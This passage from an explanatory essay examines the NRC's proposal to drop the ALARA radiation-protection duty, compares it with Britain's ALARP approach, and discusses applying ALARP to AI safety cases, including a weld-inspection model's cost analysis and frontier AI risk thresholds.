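The main dose limits would not change, but there would be more ways to exceed them. Workers could go over certain annual limits if their doses stayed within a limit covering several years. Licensees could apply for higher public limits case by case, and people caring for patients treated with radioactive drugs could volunteer for higher doses.

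The NRC would also raise its constraint on radioactive releases from 10 to 25 millirem a year. The NRC calculates that a person exposed to 25 millirem a year for 70 years would face an added risk of fatal cancer of 8.7 in 10,000, compared with 3.5 in 10,000 at 10 millirem. Licensees would have little obvious need for the higher constraint. When the Environmental Protection Agency studied airborne releases from 412 facilities for an earlier rule, most caused doses of no more than 1 millirem a year and none exceeded 10.

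### How much the change would save

In its draft analysis, the NRC estimates that the rule would save the industry about $9.53 million a year, the NRC itself about $704,000, and the state agencies that regulate radioactive materials in its place about $244,000. These figures cover the whole rule, including changes to reporting and to methods of calculating dose, so the savings from dropping ALARA must be smaller. If the entire industry saving went to the country's ninety-odd power reactors, each would save roughly $100,000 a year.

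The NRC values dose at $5,200 per person-rem, so the industry's $9.53 million saving is equivalent to about 1,830 person-rem. If licensees responded to the rule by letting collective dose rise by more than that each year, the harm would outweigh the saving. At the NRC's risk figure, 1,830 person-rem a year would cause about one fatal cancer for each year of exposure.

The new rule may bring neither the saving nor the extra dose at existing plants. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) notes that the NRC expects current licensees to comply with the rule already and would not make them change their programmes. They would save money on protection only if they chose to reduce it. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters he expected no major changes at the large reactors now running, according to McDermott.

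The stronger economic case concerns reactors not yet built. The thickness of a wall or the layout of a pump room is expensive to change later, and a designer who does not know how much protection a reviewer will demand may add more than the risk warrants. Nieh's essay *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era* objects to an "open-ended expectation" of further reductions and argues that developers should know in advance what the regulator wants. The draft analysis does not precisely quantify every benefit, so $9.53 million may understate what new designs would gain. Still, that figure is modest compared with the fourfold expansion of nuclear power that the order suggests radiation rules are holding back.

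### What would happen to doses without ALARA

Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, argues that ALARA already allows trade-offs between dose and cost and that the NRC should improve it instead of removing it. The NRC's 2021 decision supports him on the first point. Zhang quotes his colleague Chanese Forté attributing the change to the wishes of the executive branch and of companies that stand to profit from looser rules. The order did prompt the rule, and the NRC's technical findings mostly support the system it is replacing, but neither fact shows that its complaint about wasted spending is wrong.

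The health physicist Kathryn Higley notes that US workers' doses have stayed far below the 5 rem limit. Since the early 1990s, the ICRP has recommended a stricter limit, an average of 2 rem a year over five years. The NRC declined to adopt it in 1991, and in 2012 its commissioners rejected a staff recommendation to begin work on reducing the US limit. American workers therefore depend more than most on whatever keeps their doses below the legal maximum.

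It is hard to establish how much of that is due to ALARA. The NRC credits its ALARA requirements with generally low doses, though it also argues that the requirements went too far. The 5 rem limit cannot explain why doses are so far below it. But plants have other reasons to reduce exposure. Equipment that needs fewer repairs keeps workers out of radioactive areas and also keeps the reactor running, so operators would want it anyway. Researchers would need to compare similar plants with and without the duty to separate these causes, but ALARA has applied across the US industry for about fifty years. Removing it could allow that comparison if regulators keep collecting dose records and publish them.

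Higley also gives an example of how focusing narrowly on dose can do harm. A respirator reduces the radioactive material a worker inhales, but in a hot area it can cause heat stress. If the dose it averts is tiny, the worker may be safer without it. Properly applied, ALARA would lead to the same conclusion, because it does not require the smallest possible dose. But this trade-off could be missed if the radiation-protection department is responsible only for dose and another department handles heat stress.

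A regulator could lower the dose limit when it removed ALARA, to provide certainty without leaving workers exposed to higher risks. A limit of 2 rem would be as clear as one of 5 and, on the linear model, would cut the maximum legal yearly risk from 1 in 400 to 1 in 1,000. The NRC's proposal does not combine the two changes.

### Britain's different remedy

Fingleton's taskforce proposed nearly the opposite of the NRC's remedy to address excessive caution in Britain. The taskforce would keep "reasonably practicable" but relax its test from gross disproportion to proportionality, whereas the NRC would drop the word "reasonable" and give licensees a price they can use.

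The British change might reduce overspending, but it would reduce uncertainty less, because operators and inspectors would still have to argue over what counts as proportionate. The International Radiation Protection Association, a federation of professional societies, has tried to explain more clearly to practitioners what "reasonable" means. Such guidance can reduce disagreement, but an operator will rely on it only if the inspector accepts it too.

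## Can ALARP be applied to AI systems and their safety cases?

ALARP already covers some uses of AI, because the duties in the 1974 Act apply to risks from work whatever tool creates them. A factory that lets software decide which welds to repair must still keep the risk ALARP. The test is harder to apply to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), whose worst possible harms have no precedent.

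### The ALARP claim in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. The writer of a safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "this vehicle is acceptably safe", and divides it into narrower claims until test results or other evidence can support each one. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates for autonomous military systems that use machine learning, explain that "acceptably safe" typically means that the risk is both tolerable and ALARP.

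The two parts need different evidence. To show that the risk is tolerable, the developer estimates the remaining risk and compares it with a limit. To show that it is ALARP, the developer lists the further measures it could take and explains why the cost of each would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The risk from a delivery vehicle with a very low accident rate would be tolerable but not ALARP if a cheap extra sensor could halve that rate.

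The second claim is only as reliable as the search for alternatives that supports it. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend testing claims with "defeaters", specific reasons for doubt that the writer must answer. One defeater for an ALARP claim would be that a competitor already uses a safeguard that the developer has not adopted.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Journey to ALARP* (2019) requires every safety risk carried by equipment to be formally assessed, justified and declared both tolerable and ALARP. The ministry's *JSP 815 Element 4 Risk assessments and safety cases* extends the ALARP duty to all defence activities, which would include those that use AI.

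Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act requires that the remaining risk of a high-risk AI system be "judged acceptable", but van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) note in *Acceptable Misalignment* that the Act does not fully specify how to make that judgement. They propose a standard close to ALARP for autonomous robots. Developers would have to reduce the risk "as far as reasonably possible", justify the remainder publicly and keep the assessment open to revision.

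### A model that inspects welds

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to calculate when an AI system is ALARP. Three of the five authors, including Di Francesco, list HSE as an affiliation. The team trained an image classifier to label X-rays of welds as sound, cracked, porous (containing small cavities) or lacking penetration (missing metal in the joint).

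The model was right on 231 of 246 test images, or 94%. That figure cannot show whether a company should use the model, because some mistakes are much worse than others. The company pays for an unnecessary repair if the model calls a sound weld cracked, but a pressure vessel may rupture if the model misses a crack.

The study therefore compared the expected cost of three strategies. Under the manual strategy, an inspector examines every image for £350. Under the automated one, the company repairs whatever the model flags. Under the hybrid, an inspector checks an image only if the model reports cracking or lack of penetration. The costs per image include inspection, repairs and failures caused by missed defects:

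| True state of the weld | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porous | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lacking penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds because the inspector sees few of them and catches some of the model's false alarms. But the inspector never sees a cracked weld that the model has classified as sound, so the hybrid misses as many cracks as full automation does. Manual inspection is cheapest for every kind of defect.

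The model missed 2 of the 64 cracked welds and none of the 60 that lacked penetration. Di Francesco and colleagues' statistical method still implies a chance of about 1 in 64 that the model would classify a weld lacking penetration as sound. With an average failure cost of £97,500, that chance adds about £1,500 to the expected cost of each such weld.

The best strategy thus depends on what share of welds are sound. Compared with manual inspection, the hybrid saves about £306 on each sound weld and costs about £1,666 more on each defective one, if the three defects are equally common. The two strategies break even when about 84.5% of welds are sound. For 1,000 welds, the hybrid would save about £109,000 if 90% were sound, but cost about £88,000 more if only 80% were.

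The company can use the same method to decide when to stop testing. More test images are worth buying only if the results might lead it to choose a better strategy. For 100 images of welds lacking penetration, perfect knowledge of the model's reliability would be worth £5,107, so further testing, which gives imperfect knowledge, could be worth no more than that. For sound welds, more testing has no expected value because it would be unlikely to change the choice.

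Di Francesco and colleagues regard the model risk as ALARP once further testing costs more than it is worth. This is weaker than the British test because it amounts to a disproportion factor of 1. With a factor of 3, the company might have to spend up to about £15,300 on the same testing. The factor would also affect the choice of strategy. If every defect were a crack, the hybrid strategy would be cheaper than manual inspection once 87% of welds were sound. Counting the harm from failures three times would raise that threshold to about 95%. The £15,300 and 95% figures are based on treating the whole cost of a failure as harm to people, though part of it would be the company's own loss.

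An operator that already employs inspectors would face a further obstacle, since HSE does not normally accept saving money as a reason to relax a safeguard. The study also assumes that inspectors never make mistakes, which it describes as unrealistic but the hardest benchmark for the model. With realistic error rates, the hybrid might be safer as well as cheaper, which would give the operator a much better case for using it.

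### Proposals for frontier AI

The weld study could price each mistake because engineers know what weld failures cost. Writers on frontier AI have mostly borrowed the structure of ALARP without the calculation. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, described ALARP as the middle of three tiers of risk, as in HSE's framework. They also reported criticism that it is vague, encourages harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation. They recommended using numerical limits to inform decisions but not to settle them, because estimates of AI risk were so unreliable.

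*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists ALARP among the established ways to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It finds that frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. A capability threshold determines when safeguards must begin, but not when the developer has added enough. ALARP could fill that gap, although Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis handles deep uncertainty and unquantifiable harm badly.

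Feakins and colleagues make the strongest case for using ALARP. They criticise existing safety cases for frontier AI because most justify a model only just before its release. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because test flights did not crash.

Timing matters especially for ALARP. A developer can remove material about dangerous pathogens from the training data fairly cheaply before training. Afterwards, the same measure could mean retraining the model, and the developer might claim that the cost was grossly disproportionate. If reviewers accepted this, a company could escape a measure by waiting until it became expensive. A safety case should therefore record which measures the developer considered at each stage, while it could still adopt them.

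### Judging only the added risk

Many developers assess marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to a baseline. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes this kind of comparative argument, that a system is no worse than a reference system, from an argument that the remaining risk is within tolerable bounds.

The comparative argument is weak because its baseline can move. Suppose a new model adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a major cyberattack, and its developer considers this small enough to accept. A rival then takes that model as its baseline and adds the same amount. After ten such releases, the yearly chance has risen by 1 in 1,000, although each developer considered its own increase acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues compare this to boiling a frog slowly. This is a practical concern because several developers measure their risk relative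 to competitors, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

Under ALARP, the developer must also consider what else it could do to reduce risk. If a cheap filter would halve the added risk, the developer must install it, even if its model is already safer than every rival. But ALARP alone would not stop risk from accumulating. Ten developers could each take every reasonably practicable measure and still together create an intolerable risk, so someone would have to limit the total.

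Added risk is still useful for harms that exist without AI. Koessler and colleagues prefer it for cyberattacks, for example, as long as the baseline is clearly defined. They warn against letting developers count the models they expect competitors to release as part of the baseline, because each company could then justify recklessness by predicting that the others would be reckless.

### When the possible harm is unlimited

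Risk assessors usually multiply the probability of a harm by its severity. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity of that harm appears infinite. They argue that ALARP eases this problem, because a developer may deploy a model once further risk reduction would be grossly disproportionate.

If extinction is an infinite loss, any reduction in its probability has infinite value, so no finite cost can be disproportionate. A developer would have to take a measure that lowers the chance of extinction from 2 in a billion to 1 in a billion, and every other measure that lowers it at all, including not building the model. This is the "physically possible" standard that Asquith rejected in *Edwards*.

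Putting a finite value on extinction makes the calculation possible but not very informative. At £2 million per death, the deaths of 8 billion people would count as a loss of £16 quadrillion. A measure that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would be worth £16 million, and one that lowered it by one in a million would be worth £16 billion. Nobody can currently tell which of these reductions a measure would achieve, and the figures ignore future generations.

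The British framework avoids part of the problem because ALARP applies only to risks below an upper limit of tolerability. A regulator could forbid any model whose yearly chance of causing a catastrophe was above a set figure, without putting a monetary value on the catastrophe. Choosing the figure would be difficult. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in a million a year, depending on the industry and country.

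A limit must therefore come first, but it would not be enough. The developer of a model below the limit would still have to apply ALARP, and an infinite loss would again make every measure compulsory. The regulator would also need a finite value for the harm, or a stopping rule that does not depend on one, such as compliance with recognised good practice. Feakins and colleagues' claim is more plausible for ALARP as inspectors usually apply it, because they base most decisions on good practice and judgement.

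### The limit that developers have not set

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI compared the published safety frameworks of twelve AI developers with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None of the twelve developers stated how much risk it would tolerate as a combination of severity and probability. In US aviation, by contrast, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

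Some developers defined only the severity of harm. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but did not state what probability of such a harm would be acceptable. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. Google DeepMind set no acceptance criteria for misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions.

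The review dates from December 2025 and covers written commitments, so companies may have since revised their frameworks or may have stricter limits that they haven't published. But from the published evidence, an outsider could not check whether any of these developers' models was in the region where ALARP applies.

### Can the other difficulties be overcome?

A developer can sometimes make an ALARP decision without knowing a probability, by calculating the smallest benefit that would justify a measure. Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million and might prevent an attack that would kill 10,000 people. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million and the disproportion factor is 10, the developer must adopt the safeguard if it prevents at least half an expected death, which means lowering the chance of the attack by at least 1 in 20,000. Experts who cannot agree on the exact reduction may still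 agree that it is larger than that. This method works best for cheap measures against large but finite harms.

The shortage of recognised good practice is a more serious problem. Feakins and colleagues note that frontier AI lacks the established standards from which engineers in other industries derive safety requirements. Stelling and colleagues' scores suggest that the best provisions in existing frameworks could be a starting point. The median framework scored 18%, but a developer that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would score 54%. Under HSE's approach, though, other companies do not have to adopt one company's precaution until the regulator has evaluated it. The scores also reflect only what companies promise, not whether the measures work.

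It is also unclear whether a developer could count the loss of its competitive position as a cost. HSE lets operators count lost production but not production that is only delayed, and a postponed model launch could be either. If the loss counted, safety measures would look more expensive as competition intensified, and the duty would weaken when it was most needed. A developer might reply that delay would let a less careful rival take the lead. ALARP allows for this argument because it concerns risk, and a duty holder may subtract any new danger a measure creates from the measure's safety benefit. But the developer has an obvious interest in believing that its rival is more dangerous, and would need evidence for that claim.

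*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that their activities keep risks below limits set by a regulator. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as *Edwards* put it on the mine owner, so the developer can't use ignorance as an excuse. However, Koessler and colleagues warn that numerical limits give companies a reason to understate their risks, so somebody independent has to check the estimates.

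No regulator does this for frontier AI in the way HSE does for chemical plants, but the EU comes closest. Since August 2025, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have had to evaluate them for systemic risks. EU law requires the regulator's demands to be proportionate, and *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains how this could work: an evaluation must provide useful information about the risk, no equally effective evaluation may be less burdensome, and the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit.

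The last condition resembles gross disproportion, but it limits the regulator, whereas ALARP requires the developer itself to look for further measures. The condition also depends on the provider's size and capacity, which ALARP does not consider. But Mougan and colleagues would consider how far a provider had created its own constraints. A similar rule in ALARP would address developers that wait until a safeguard becomes expensive.

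They suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to more expensive ones only if the results are worrying or unclear. For example, to find out whether a model can discover software vulnerabilities, a regulator could first require a test that directs the model to the faulty code. If the model fails even with this help, it is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, and testing can stop. If it succeeds, the regulator can require more realistic tests.

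Any such decision would soon need revisiting, because a new version of a model may have new abilities and a safeguard that was too expensive last year may be cheap now. Di Francesco and colleagues propose reopening the safety case whenever a developer retrains the model or monitoring casts doubt on one of the case's assumptions. But repeated review cannot make up for hazards that nobody has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit frontier AI, because safety cases work best for mature systems with well-understood risks and could create false confidence about unpredictable failures.
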